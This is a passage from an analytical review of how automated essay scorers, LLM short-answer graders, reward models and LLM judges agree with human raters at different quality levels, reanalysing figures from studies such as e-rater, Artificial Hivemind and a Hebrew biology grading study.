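When two assignments' official marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. Corsi and colleagues cite two smaller studies with similar results. Lundgren (2024) found that machine marks clustered toward the middle of the scale. Wetzler and colleagues (2025) found that machines marked weak psychology essays more leniently than instructors did, and strong ones more harshly.

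A second human marker would also compress the marks somewhat. If two markers' marks are equally spread out, assignments that the first marks 10 points apart will differ in the second's marks by an average of 10 times the correlation between the two markers. For compulsory courses in British psychology degrees, Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93, which would mean an average difference of 4.7 to 9.3 points. The models compressed marks more than even the least consistent of these pairs. The comparison is rough because those correlations come from older studies of other students, and some optional courses had lower ones. Each of the 761 assignments had only one official mark, so the study couldn't directly measure agreement between human markers.

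The errors also varied between universities within the same band. For assignments with marks in the 60s, the models' average mark was off by 2.4 points at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan. Over all assignments, the gap in average error between these two universities was 3.1 points, and differences in the mix of marks explained only 12% of it. Agreement by band at one university is therefore a poor predictor of agreement at another, even with the same models and prompts.

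### Overall agreement in testing programs

Testing programs have published agreement figures for decades, but mostly for all essays together. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) evaluated e-rater, the scoring engine that ETS had used since 1999. They used more than 25,000 essays from ten groups of test takers. Two human readers had scored each essay on a six-point scale. Attali and Burstein fitted e-rater to the first reader's scores and compared its output with the second reader's.

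In nine of the ten groups, e-rater agreed with the second reader at least as well as the first reader did. For the sixth-grade essays, kappa between e-rater and the second reader was 0.31 when e-rater used a separate model for each topic, while kappa between the two readers was below 0.30. The exception was the argument essay on the GMAT, a business school admission test, where e-rater's kappa with the second reader was 0.32 and the two readers agreed better with each other than that.

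e-rater reached these figures without compressing its scores. Its developers gave its scores the same average and spread as one human reader's, because they wanted it to serve as a second reader alongside a person. Attali and Burstein note that a narrower spread would generally have produced higher agreement. A developer who aims only for the best overall figure therefore has a reason to leave the ends of the scale underused.

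In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a competition between automated scorers, and Shermis and Hamner concluded in a widely publicized study that machines were as accurate as human readers. Uto reports a higher kappa for a strong automated scorer than between human raters on the ASAP essays, which come from this competition.

Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the 2012 study's data and methods did not support its conclusion. One objection is that the study never defined the writing ability it was measuring. Another is that half of the samples were one-paragraph responses, not essays. The second matters for any comparison by score band because short-answer scorers tend to have the most trouble with partly correct answers, and an average over both kinds of writing could hide opposite patterns.

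State tests use automated scoring on a much larger scale. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, an engine scored 9.7 million reading and writing responses that spring, and about 72% of them received no human score. Every test question met the criteria for how closely the engine's scores had to match human scores. On individual rubric scores, the engine's exact agreement with people could be at most 5.25 percentage points below human-human agreement, and its quadratic weighted kappa at most 0.10 below the human-human kappa. For an essay's summed score, kappa had to be at least 0.70. The average machine and human scores also had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of each other.

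The report gives agreement by question, rubric dimension and student group. It also shows how often each score occurred, but its tables do not give agreement at each score point, either between two human raters or between a human rater and the engine.

A scorer can pass checks like these and still do badly at the ends of the scale. The TOEFL model had a kappa of 0.702 across the three bands. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, its average differs from the raters' by only 0.02 standard deviations, because the essays it placed too high and too low nearly cancel out. It would pass both of the Texas criteria for summed scores, even though it placed 42% of the low essays in a higher band. The Texas engine may do better at the ends, but criteria calculated over all essays can't show whether it does.

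### Why the ends come out worst

Very weak and very strong essays are rare in most exams. Only 11% of the TOEFL essays were rated low, and 29 of the 450 American school essays scored 5 or 6. A scorer trained on such a collection has few examples of either extreme to learn from. Adding examples helps. When Idowu and Almasoud showed the single-agent grader two sample essays for each score, its exact agreement on essays scored 5 rose from 7.7% to 30.8%.

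But every score had the same number of samples, and the grader still did half as well on 5s as on 4s. The French results also count against scarcity as the main cause. A1 had about half as many essays as A2, yet most scorers did as well or nearly as well on it.

Regression to the mean also lowers agreement at the ends, but it cannot fully explain the British results, because nobody had trained the three language models on the universities' marks. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the models have their own learned expectation of a typical mark and give marks close to it.

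The researchers tried to correct this by changing the prompt. Telling the models how often each grade usually occurs reduced the average error by about half a point for Claude and Gemini, but not for GPT. Adding an instruction to avoid bunching marks in the middle helped none of the models and made Claude slightly less accurate.

Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks afterward reduced its average error from 7.39 to 6.71 points and raised its kappa from 0.39 to 0.46. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised kappa further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.58, because stretching also magnifies mistakes. Compression is therefore partly a sensible way to limit large mistakes when a scorer has this much error.

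Averaging the three models' marks did not remove the compression either. The three marks were all above or all below the official mark on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if the models' errors were independent. The official marks may explain some of this overlap. If a human marker was unusually generous with an assignment, three accurate models would all appear to undermark it.

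Human raters also contribute to the problem if they avoid extreme scores, a habit Zhang calls scale shrinkage, because this leaves even fewer 1s and 6s for a scorer to learn from. The habit causes disagreement when raters differ in how readily they use the ends of the scale. Two equally good essays can then get a 5 and a 6 depending on who reads them, and no scorer can predict which will get the 6. If every rater gave a 5 to essays that deserved a 6, a machine that copied them would agree perfectly with the reference scores, which usually come from the same raters.

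The second French set suggests indirectly that people also find some levels harder than others. Wilkens and colleagues compared two randomly chosen raters per essay with the reference from the full group. The two sets of ratings matched the reference on 59% and 65% of essays, but their F1 scores, averaged over the six levels, were only 0.51 and 0.56. Rare levels count as much as common ones in that average, so the raters probably did worse on the rare ones. The best machine scorer had almost no such gap, with 67% exact agreement and an average F1 of 0.66.

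If the rare levels in that set are the lowest and highest, as in most exams, agreement between human raters also falls at the ends of the scale. The rating scale itself may partly explain the drop at the top. Wilkens and colleagues point out that the official European level descriptions sometimes have no entry for C2 and refer the reader back to C1, so raters have to decide where C1 ends and C2 begins.

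## Short-answer grading: agreement on partly correct answers

Short-answer scoring provides the clearest evidence that models agree less with humans on responses of middling quality. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found that most of the language models they tested agreed well with a human expert on entirely wrong and entirely right answers, but much less well on partly correct ones. A second human expert agreed closely with the first at every level of quality.

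The researchers, from the Weizmann Institute of Science and ETS, used two biology questions that high-school students had answered in Hebrew. One asks how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke impairs exercise, and the other asks why a man with too few red blood cells finds exercise difficult. Both use the same rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer mentions a change in energy production. An answer's score is the number of criteria it meets, from 0 to 10.

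The expert who had developed the questions and the rubric scored 152 test answers to each question as the reference. A second biology education expert then scored the same answers. Three of the four machine scorers were general language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each criterion, they received instructions and up to ten scored examples, half positive and half negative. Each model judged every criterion three times, and the majority verdict counted. The fourth scorer was an encoder, a smaller kind of language model that turns text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing a reply. The researchers had fine-tuned it on answers from 669 earlier students.

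The study measured the distance between a scorer and the reference as the number of criteria on which the two differed. The table gives the average distance for the smoking question at six of the eleven score levels.

| Scorer | Score 0 | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 6 | Score 8 | Score 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 0.80 | 1.95 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 0.09 |
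| GPT-4o, ten examples | 0.60 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 2.43 | 1.38 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples | 1.10 | 1.32 | 2.25 | 2.96 | 1.38 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ten examples | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.33 | 1.61 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Second expert | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2 graded almost every criterion correctly on fully correct answers, but it graded about three in ten incorrectly on answers that met six criteria. The second expert's average distance stayed below 0.7 at every level on both questions. GPT-5.2 was no better overall than GPT-4o with the same number of examples.

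GPT-4o made fewer errors on partly correct answers when it was given more examples. With two examples per criterion, it was wrong on an average of 3.1 criteria for answers that scored 4 to 7, on both questions. With ten examples, the average fell to 2.3 for the smoking question and 2.5 for the anemia question. On the smoking question, though, eight examples gave a worse result than four. The fine-tuned encoder's average in this score range was 1.2 on one question and 1.3 on the other, and the second expert's was 0.3 on both.

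Gurin Schleifer and colleagues conclude that the amount of task-specific data largely determines how poorly models grade partly correct answers. That is plausible, but the encoder differed from the other models in more than the amount of data. It was a Hebrew model trained mostly on labels by the expert who also supplied the reference scores, so it could learn how that expert settled borderline cases, which the prompts may not have explained. The second expert had a similar advantage because the two had scored earlier answers together and reviewed the rubric before the test. On partly correct answers to the smoking question, Claude came close to the encoder, at 1.4, with only ten examples per criterion. Extra data also didn't help everywhere. The encoder missed an average of 1.18 criteria on fully correct anemia answers, while the GPT models missed none.

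### Why fixed error rates cannot produce the hump

Scoring each answer takes ten yes-or-no decisions, and the mistakes a scorer can make depend on how many criteria the answer meets. If it meets none, the only possible mistake is giving undue credit, and if it meets all ten, the only possible mistake is missing a criterion that was met. Both mistakes are possible on a partly correct answer, so a scorer might look worse there even if no single decision is harder. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their published averages are enough to test it.

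Suppose each criterion has a fixed false-credit rate (how often the scorer credits it when it is absent) and a fixed miss rate (how often the scorer overlooks it when it is present). Neither rate depends on the rest of the answer. Then

expected distance = sum of miss rates for the criteria met + sum of false-credit rates for the criteria not met.

The expected distance is the sum of all ten false-credit rates at score 0 and the sum of all ten miss rates at score 10. At scores in between, each criterion contributes only one of its two rates, so the expected distance cannot exceed the sum of the distances at scores 0 and 10. For GPT-5.2 on the smoking question, that limit is 1.10 + 0.09 = 1.19, but the actual distance at score 6 is 2.96.

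| Scorer | Smoking: sum of the ends | Smoking: largest distance between them | Anemia: sum of the ends | Anemia: largest distance between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 0.78 | 2.43 | 0.29 | 2.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 0.71 | 2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.61 | 7.75 | 5.14 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Second expert | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

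The limit is generous, because if all ten criteria were equally difficult, the distances would lie on a straight line between the two ends, and GPT-5.2 would be wrong on only about half a criterion at score 6. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain its excess of 1.77. GPT-5.2's distances had a standard deviation of about one criterion, so even with only about ten answers at each end, the excess is more than three standard errors. The GPT models must therefore have higher error rates on partly correct answers than on those at the extremes, which means that partly correct answers are inherently harder for them to grade.

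The encoder is well over the limit on the smoking question, but its small excess on the anemia question could easily be due to chance. The second expert is also over the limit, with an average distance of 0.05 at the two ends of the range but 0.23 on partly correct smoking answers and 0.34 on partly correct anemia answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues describe human agreement as stable across the range. That is fair in comparison with the models, but people also seem to find partly correct answers slightly harder to grade.

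Mistakes in the reference scores could also raise the distance in the middle of the range. But unless both experts made the same mistakes, this can't explain most of the increase, because the second expert would have disagreed with the reference scores too.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that entirely right and entirely wrong answers give clearer signals, while partly correct ones require more interpretation of the rubric. Another possibility is a halo effect, in which a scorer's overall impression of an answer influences its verdict on each criterion. Such a scorer would do well on entirely right or wrong answers, where all ten verdicts are the same, and badly on partly correct ones. It would tend to overlook criteria that weak answers meet and credit strong answers for criteria they don't meet. The study did not examine the direction of errors, so it can't establish which explanation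 is right.

### Limits of the biology study

Claude's results on the anemia question don't fit the pattern. On average, it credited answers that met none of the ten criteria with 5.57 of them. Its error fell fairly steadily as the answers improved, to 2.18 on fully correct ones. This is roughly what would happen if Claude credited 56% of unmet criteria and missed 22% of met ones, regardless of the answer's quality. Yet on the smoking question, with the same rubric, Claude was the best of the models that weren't fine-tuned. The researchers took their prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o and did not adapt them to the newer models, which may have contributed to both Claude's failure and GPT-5.2's lack of progress.

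The two questions are also very similar, so the study is close to a single test of one kind of answer. Each question has 152 answers, or about 14 per score level on average, and some levels have fewer. For the smoking question, the averages at score 9 are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six answers received that score. The hump is too large and too consistent across the GPT versions to depend on a few answers, but its exact height at any one score is uncertain.

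### Earlier reports

Some of the first tests of GPT-4 as a grader showed signs of the pattern. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Can an AI-tool grade assignments in an introductory physics course?*, had it grade 25 solutions to a problem about a discharging capacitor, about 15 times each. GPT-4 recognized clearly correct and clearly incorrect solutions fairly reliably, but its scores for partly correct ones varied more around the trend. For example, it always gave one near-perfect solution 4 out of 4 for its argument, while its scores for another solution averaged 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Repeated scores can't vary much when their average is close to the end of the scale, which explains some of this difference. The test was also small, GPT models had written all the solutions, and Kortemeyer was the only human grader.

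*LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education* (Grévisse, 2024) compared machine marks with one human grader's marks on 2,288 real answers. Plots of the differences between two sets of marks normally sort answers by the average of the two marks, so they narrow at the ends whatever the grader does. This could explain why the study's plots seemed to show more agreement on completely wrong and completely correct answers. On answers that the human had marked fully wrong, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro both gave a median of a third of the available marks. GPT-4 did better when it gave full marks, since the human had also given full marks to 91% of those answers, but it withheld full marks from many others that deserved them.

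Chang and Ginter (2024), in *Automatic Short Answer Grading for Finnish with ChatGPT*, also found leniency toward weak answers. Teachers failed 59 of 200 answers to pass-or-fail questions. GPT-3.5 failed 18 without examples and 53 when the prompt included one example of each grade. Chang and Ginter compare how often teachers and the model gave each grade, not how often the two agreed at each grade, so their results show a bias but not whether agreement is lower on partly correct answers.

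### Newer tests

A much larger study with a newer model supports the biology results. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade 520 handwritten exam submissions, most of them from India's selection for the International Physics Olympiad. They compared its marks with the official ones on 7,058 question parts. In the second of two grading rounds, which used improved instructions, GPT-5.5 exactly matched the official mark on 80% of the parts officially given zero and 87% of those given full marks, but only 32.8% of those given a mark in between.

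This comparison exaggerates the problem, because zero and full marks are single values, while a part worth four marks allows seven levels of partial credit in half-mark steps. GPT-5.5 gave partial credit to 86% of the parts that officially earned it. But its errors do seem to be larger on partly correct answers. When both the examiners and the model gave partial credit, their marks differed by 0.72 on average. The model gave marks to one in five of the parts that had earned nothing, and its partial awards on these were about one mark. Its average error on them was therefore only around 0.2, unless it gave many of them full marks. The gap may partly reflect the length of the questions, since parts worth more marks leave more room for both partial credit and large errors.

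One examiner gave each official mark and a second examiner checked it, so the study has no independent human score to compare with the 32.8%. Some of the disagreement may be what normally occurs between two examiners.

Much of the difficulty may come from the rubric. One three-mark question in the physics study asked for a diagram and a mathematical description of a quantum search algorithm. The original rubric left graders to decide how many marks an incomplete answer deserved. Pathak and colleagues replaced it with five specific items worth half a mark or one mark each. GPT-5.5's exact agreement with the official marks rose from 15% to 45%, and its average error fell from 1.1 marks to 0.4. The researchers wrote the new rubric after inspecting disagreements on the same exam, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new answers.

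Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) report a similar effect on people in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*. Four physics instructors and GPT-4o scored ten handwritten answers with a rubric that asked for overall judgments of six skills, then ten other answers with a detailed checklist. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ much more between answers than between raters. With the first rubric, the correlation among the instructors was 0.92 for very good and very poor answers together, but only 0.28 for middling ones. With the checklist, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.89.

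The 0.28 figure is weak evidence that people disagree more in the middle. It reflects extreme range restriction, since it comes from three answers with average scores between 11.5 and 14.25 out of 18, while the averages of the other seven ranged from 4.75 to 18. The instructors' scores for the three middling answers had an average standard deviation of 2.1 points, the same as for the two worst answers. The instructors agreed clearly more closely only on the best answers.

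GPT-4o's errors on the second set are harder to dismiss. With the checklist alone, it agreed with the instructors reasonably well on middling answers. When the researchers added one worked example, the intraclass correlation for the five scorers together fell to between −0.09 and 0.14 on those answers, but stayed at 0.86 or more on the very good and very poor ones. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o gave an average of 3 out of 20 to an answer the instructors gave 14.5. The example was a perfect answer, which doesn't show a model how to award partial credit. So the benefit of more examples in the biology study may depend on including both positive and negative ones.

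*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compared four models with human graders on 1,200 answers. Unlike some other newer studies, it inferred that the models were not erratic at particular grades, because several correlation measures gave similar results. But a correlation over all answers can't establish that. In the Olympiad study, for example, total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.93 to 0.96, even though exact agreement on partial credit was low.

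Researchers also disagree about whether models struggle on the same questions as people. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, had three people and six models grade 902 answers to 12 medical questions as 0, 0.5 or 1. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 with the majority human score, close to the 0.90 to 0.92 between pairs of people. Four of the five questions on which people agreed least were also among the worst for the two best models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, the short-answer meta-analysis, found no such relationship, and some of the questions that people found easiest to score were the hardest for models.

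Both findings rest on about a dozen questions or fewer. In the medical study, the majority human score is also less reliable on questions where the graders disagree, which lowers a model's kappa there even if the model is no worse. However, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* agrees with the biology study that encoders do better than models that generate text, like the GPT series, and reports an average gap of 0.37 in quadratic weighted kappa.

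### Why essays show the opposite pattern

A scorer can give a middling essay the right overall score without identifying exactly what is wrong with it. To score a biology answer correctly, it has to identify which criteria the answer meets. There is one way to meet none of the ten criteria and one way to meet all of them, but there are 252 ways to meet five, so a general impression of quality is much less useful for answers in the middle of the range. A rubric-based reward, in which a model checks a response against a written list of criteria, works like the biology scorers. A reward model trained on pairs of responses gives one overall score, as essay scorers do.

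The short-answer and essay scales also differ in what their endpoints mean. A short answer that meets none of the ten criteria may be blank or irrelevant, and one that meets all ten contains everything required for full marks. Essay scales have no such natural endpoints, since an essay that deserves a 6 is only somewhat better than one that deserves a 5.

Many essay scorers also regress to the mean because they learn to predict overall scores, as the TOEFL model in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* did. The prompts in the biology study had equal numbers of positive and negative examples for each criterion and didn't show the models how often each total score occurred. But training on scores only partly explains the regression, since the coursework markers described earlier compressed their marks without it. *MAGIC* (2025) similarly reports that a language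 model's scores for GRE essays stayed close to the average while people used the full range. The biology encoder learned from hundreds of scored answers to predict each criterion separately, not the total, and it still did worse in the middle of the range than at the bottom.

The choice of statistic accounts for another part of the difference. Suppose an answer meets the first five criteria, and a model credits the first three plus two that the answer doesn't meet. The distance is 4 because the model misjudges four criteria, but its total is still 5, so exact agreement on the total would count this as a match. Errors can cancel this way only on partly correct answers, because when an answer meets all or none of the criteria, every error changes the total in the same direction.

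Opposite errors can cancel in the total, which can greatly raise exact agreement on partly correct answers. If a scorer gets each of the ten criteria wrong 30% of the time, independently, its average distance (the number of criteria it gets wrong) is 3 at every score level. Its total would be exactly right for 27% of the answers that deserve a 5, but for only 3% of those that deserve a 0. For GPT-5.2 on the smoking question, if errors were independent and occurred at its actual rates, exact agreement would be 31% at score 0, 25% at score 6 and 91% at score 10. Agreement is still lowest at score 6, but only slightly lower than at score 0, although the average distance is nearly three times as large. Real errors may cancel less often, especially if a model gives undeserved credit more often than it withholds deserved credit.

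Measuring exact agreement can still reveal disagreement over partly correct answers. Pathak and colleagues compared total marks for each question part, just as essay studies compare overall scores, and still found the lowest agreement on partial credit.

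## Reward models and model judges: agreement by response quality

Reward models agree less with people when the responses are similar in quality. Studies have found this among high-scoring responses and on open-ended prompts with many acceptable answers. Small quality gaps and range restriction would lower any scorer's agreement with people in these cases, so the studies are only indirect evidence about whether reward models get worse in the middle of the quality range.

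### Accuracy among high-scoring responses

In an early study at the AI company Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained and tested reward models on about 140,000 choices by crowdworkers. The crowdworkers talked with language models, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The researchers discarded choices where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, so the reward models were neither trained nor tested on the closest calls.

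Bai and colleagues then looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that the reward models' accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability, and that the training data contained few excellent responses. They also point out that two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores, and that pairs with similar scores are harder to rank at any level of quality.

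Much of the fall in agreement could occur because better responses have more similar scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one reward point. Two random responses are then 1.13 points apart on average, but two random responses from the top half are only 0.66 points apart. A perfect reward model would match about 73% of people's choices between random responses and 65% of their choices between responses from the top half.

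In the same paper, Bai and colleagues compared accuracy with the size of the score gap, and for reward models trained only on helpfulness it closely followed the Bradley–Terry formula. An evaluator could test this explanation by calculating the accuracy that the formula predicts for the pairs above each threshold. If actual accuracy matched the prediction, small gaps would explain the whole fall. If it was lower, the reward model would also be worse at judging good responses. The match over all pairs isn't enough to tell, because errors in different parts of the quality range could cancel out.

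The threshold result is also weak evidence about middling responses. The threshold is based on the reward models' own scores, and people might have put many of the responses in a different band. Raising the threshold removes poor responses first and middling ones later, so the result compares the best responses with all the responses together. If agreement declined toward the top, that would resemble the results for the essay scorers that did badly on essays scored 5 or 6, not those for the short-answer graders that did badly on partly correct answers.

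Some of the reward models' worst errors were unrelated to small gaps between responses. On a separate set of comparisons, the largest model was confidently wrong about three pairs. In each, one response admitted ignorance and the other was thorough and well written but misleading. For example, the model strongly preferred a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections to a reply that suggested a web search. Anthropic researchers wrote both responses, while the reward model had been trained only on text from language models, which may have contributed to the error. People might also disagree about which response is better, since the honest one is not much help.

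### Similar responses to open-ended prompts

*Artificial Hivemind* has many more human judgments per response. It uses 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a two-sentence ad for mobile car detailing, and 15 varied responses to each from a large pool of language models. Twenty-five people rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. People also compared 500 pairs of responses to the same prompts, with 25 judgments per pair, for another 12,500 labels.

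The researchers compared these labels with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. They also tested two models as judges, GPT-4o and the smaller Prometheus, which is fine-tuned for evaluation. They ran each model with two rubrics, one for overall quality and one for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and counted each combination as a separate judge, for four in total.

To find responses of similar quality, *Artificial Hivemind* discarded those with unusually high or low average ratings. The strictest filter removed responses rated more than half an interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third, leaving 598 of 750. All six reward models agreed less with people on the remaining responses, which the paper attributes to training on pairs with clearer differences in quality.

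But removing extreme ratings narrows the range by design. If a scorer has a correlation of r with the ratings on the full set, and the selection multiplies the ratings' standard deviation by u, the correlation falls to

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

even if the scorer's errors stay the same. For ratings that follow a bell curve, the strictest selection gives a u of 0.69. The last column of the table uses that value.

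| Reward model | All responses | Similar responses | Expected from range restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Range restriction would therefore produce about four fifths of the average fall, though this estimate depends on how the ratings are distributed. If all the discarded responses had been poor, the expected average would be 0.26, and range restriction would explain about three fifths of the fall. The remaining difference is 0.02 to 0.05, compared with a standard error of about 0.04 for a correlation based on 598 responses.

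As a control, the study also measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text higher probability, using 56 language models not trained as scorers. Low perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.36 on average over all responses and about 0.26 on the similar ones, which is what range restriction predicts. Perplexity involves no training on pairs, yet it lost nearly as much agreement as the reward models did, so it is hard to attribute most of their loss to their training.

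Another way of choosing similar responses supports the same explanation. When the researchers took the most similar 40% of responses from the whole pool, the reward models' average correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the method. When they took the most similar 40% within each prompt, it stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. Selecting within prompts preserves the differences between prompts, so the ratings still vary enough to keep the correlation up. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that a reward model can rank similar responses to the same prompt.

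The paired comparisons are a better test of that. Across all 500 pairs, the six reward models' score differences had an average correlation of only 0.20 with people's preferences. If both followed a bell curve, the models would pick the response people preferred about 56% of the time. QRM Gemma 27B, one of the best models on RewardBench 2, had a correlation of 0.05. That benchmark mainly tests correctness, and these prompts have no correct answer.

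On the 60% of pairs that people most often called similar, the reward models' average correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.09. Removing the 40% of pairs with the largest average preferences would have lowered it to about 0.10 through range restriction alone. Selecting pairs by how many people called them similar is less direct and probably narrowed the range less, so the correlation may have fallen slightly more than range restriction explains. Perplexity's correlation fell by about 40% on the same pairs, compared with 55% for the reward models, which supports this. The correlation for GPT-4o's overall ratings fell by only a quarter, from 0.24 to 0.18. With 300 pairs, though, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.06, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

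### Responses that divide people

*Artificial Hivemind* also examined responses on which the 25 people disagreed. It ranked responses by the entropy of their human ratings, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the five points. The reward models' average correlation with the average human rating was 0.33 on all responses, 0.29 on the 120 with the highest entropy, 0.18 on the top 60 and −0.07 on the top 30.

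This is the closest the study comes to testing the middle band. Entropy is zero when everyone rates a response 5, and highest when five people choose each rating, which makes the average exactly 3. Responses with very high entropy are therefore likely to have averages near the middle. The correlation may fall because agreement is worse for mid-quality responses, or because averages clustered near 3 leave little variation to predict (range restriction). A correlation based on 30 responses also has a standard error of about 0.19.

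The result also depends on how the researchers measured disagreement. When they ranked responses by the share of people who did not give the most common rating, the average correlation was 0.36 on the top 120 and 0.38 on the top 30, slightly higher than on the full set. The paper describes its findings as consistent across measures, but the correlation for reward models did not fall on this one.

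For pairs, the researchers used the formula

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the "similar" votes) / all votes.

The formula gives 0.5 if the votes split evenly between the two responses, but also if all 25 people agree that the responses are similar. It therefore measures how small the net preference is, so choosing pairs with high values again restricts the range of human preferences.

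On the 65% of pairs with the highest values, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17 for the Tulu reward model and from 0.24 to 0.03 for GPT-4o's overall ratings. Range restriction alone would reduce them to about 0.22 and 0.12. Both correlations were lower, so agreement may really be somewhat weaker when people have no clear favorite, but the sampling error is again large enough to explain much of the difference.

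A second group of people might do no better than the models on these responses. With 25 ratings per response, an evaluator could check this by splitting the raters into three groups, one to define the quality bands, one to supply the reference and one to serve as the human comparison. The paper's tables compare the models with all 25 raters together and report results for similar or disputed responses, not for each quality level.

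Dividing the 750 responses into three equal bands would put 250 in each, enough to detect a large dip in agreement in the middle band but not a small one. The analysis would also have to group the 15 responses to each prompt, because a reward model may make similar errors on all of them.

### The top and bottom of a human ranking

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used one-word and short answers to compare how well reward models agree with people at the two ends of a human ranking. The ranking came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things, people or concepts, such as a bike lane and sliced bread, and asks which they rank higher. The site had built it from 1.8 million choices that more than 12,000 people made about some 7,500 items.

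Ten reward models scored each item's name as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of items the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. The share of pairs in the same order is (tau + 1)/2.

| Items | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
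| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.29 | about 65% |
| 100 ranked highest by people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| 100 ranked lowest by people | 0.08 | 54% |

Agreement was lower within each group of 100 than over the whole list, as expected from range restriction, because each group covers little more than 1% of the ranking. The difference in agreement between the top and bottom groups is more interesting but uncertain. For one reward model and 100 items, tau has a standard error of about 0.07, and averaging ten models with similar rankings reduces it only somewhat. The human ranking may also be less reliable at one end than the other. Items averaged 479 comparisons each, but a few had only six, so chance could easily have shifted some of these items by hundreds of places.

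Other results in the study suggest that reward models distinguish more finely among good answers than among bad ones. Christian and colleagues had the models score every token in their vocabularies, up to 256,000 words and word fragments, as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The scores were more spread out at the top than at the bottom. In eight of the ten models, they also rose more steeply with a word's emotional tone among positive words than among negative ones.

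When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, and scores were more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones, although only five of the ten models showed this clearly. On average, then, the models were more sensitive to differences among words that suited the question, whether positive or negative. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may become less sensitive to differences among low-quality responses because annotators are usually asked only which response is better, never which is worse.

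A wider spread of scores could include differences that people don't agree with, though the ranking results suggest that at least some of the extra differences are right. But a low rank on EloEverything doesn't mean that an answer is badly written or inaccurate. The lowest-ranked item was the Holocaust, which is a terrible answer to a question about greatness but has little in common with a weak essay or a confused explanation. People may feel neutral about a word in the middle of the ranking, while a middling response from a language model often combines useful and faulty parts. The study is therefore better evidence about how reward models treat extremes than about how they treat the levels of quality found in ordinary use.

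### Model judges beside a human panel

The data in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough comparison between models and an additional person on the same responses. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on each of three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100).

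Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is lowered by any difference between two scores, not just differences in ranking. On the 0–5 scale, the six models' average scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.853 with the twelve people's average scores. But this figure combines clear-cut tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are, with open-ended ones, such as rating answers to general questions.

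The published reliability of the human panel makes it possible to estimate how well one additional person would have agreed with it. If the average of twelve people has a reliability of R, a single person has a reliability of

r = R / (12 − 11R),

and a new person's expected intraclass correlation with the panel is r / (r + 0.54 × (1 − r)). The factor of 0.54 is the average of one person's error variance and the panel's, which is one twelfth as large. The last column of the table gives these estimates.

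| Benchmark | What raters judged | Six models with the panel | One more person with the panel |
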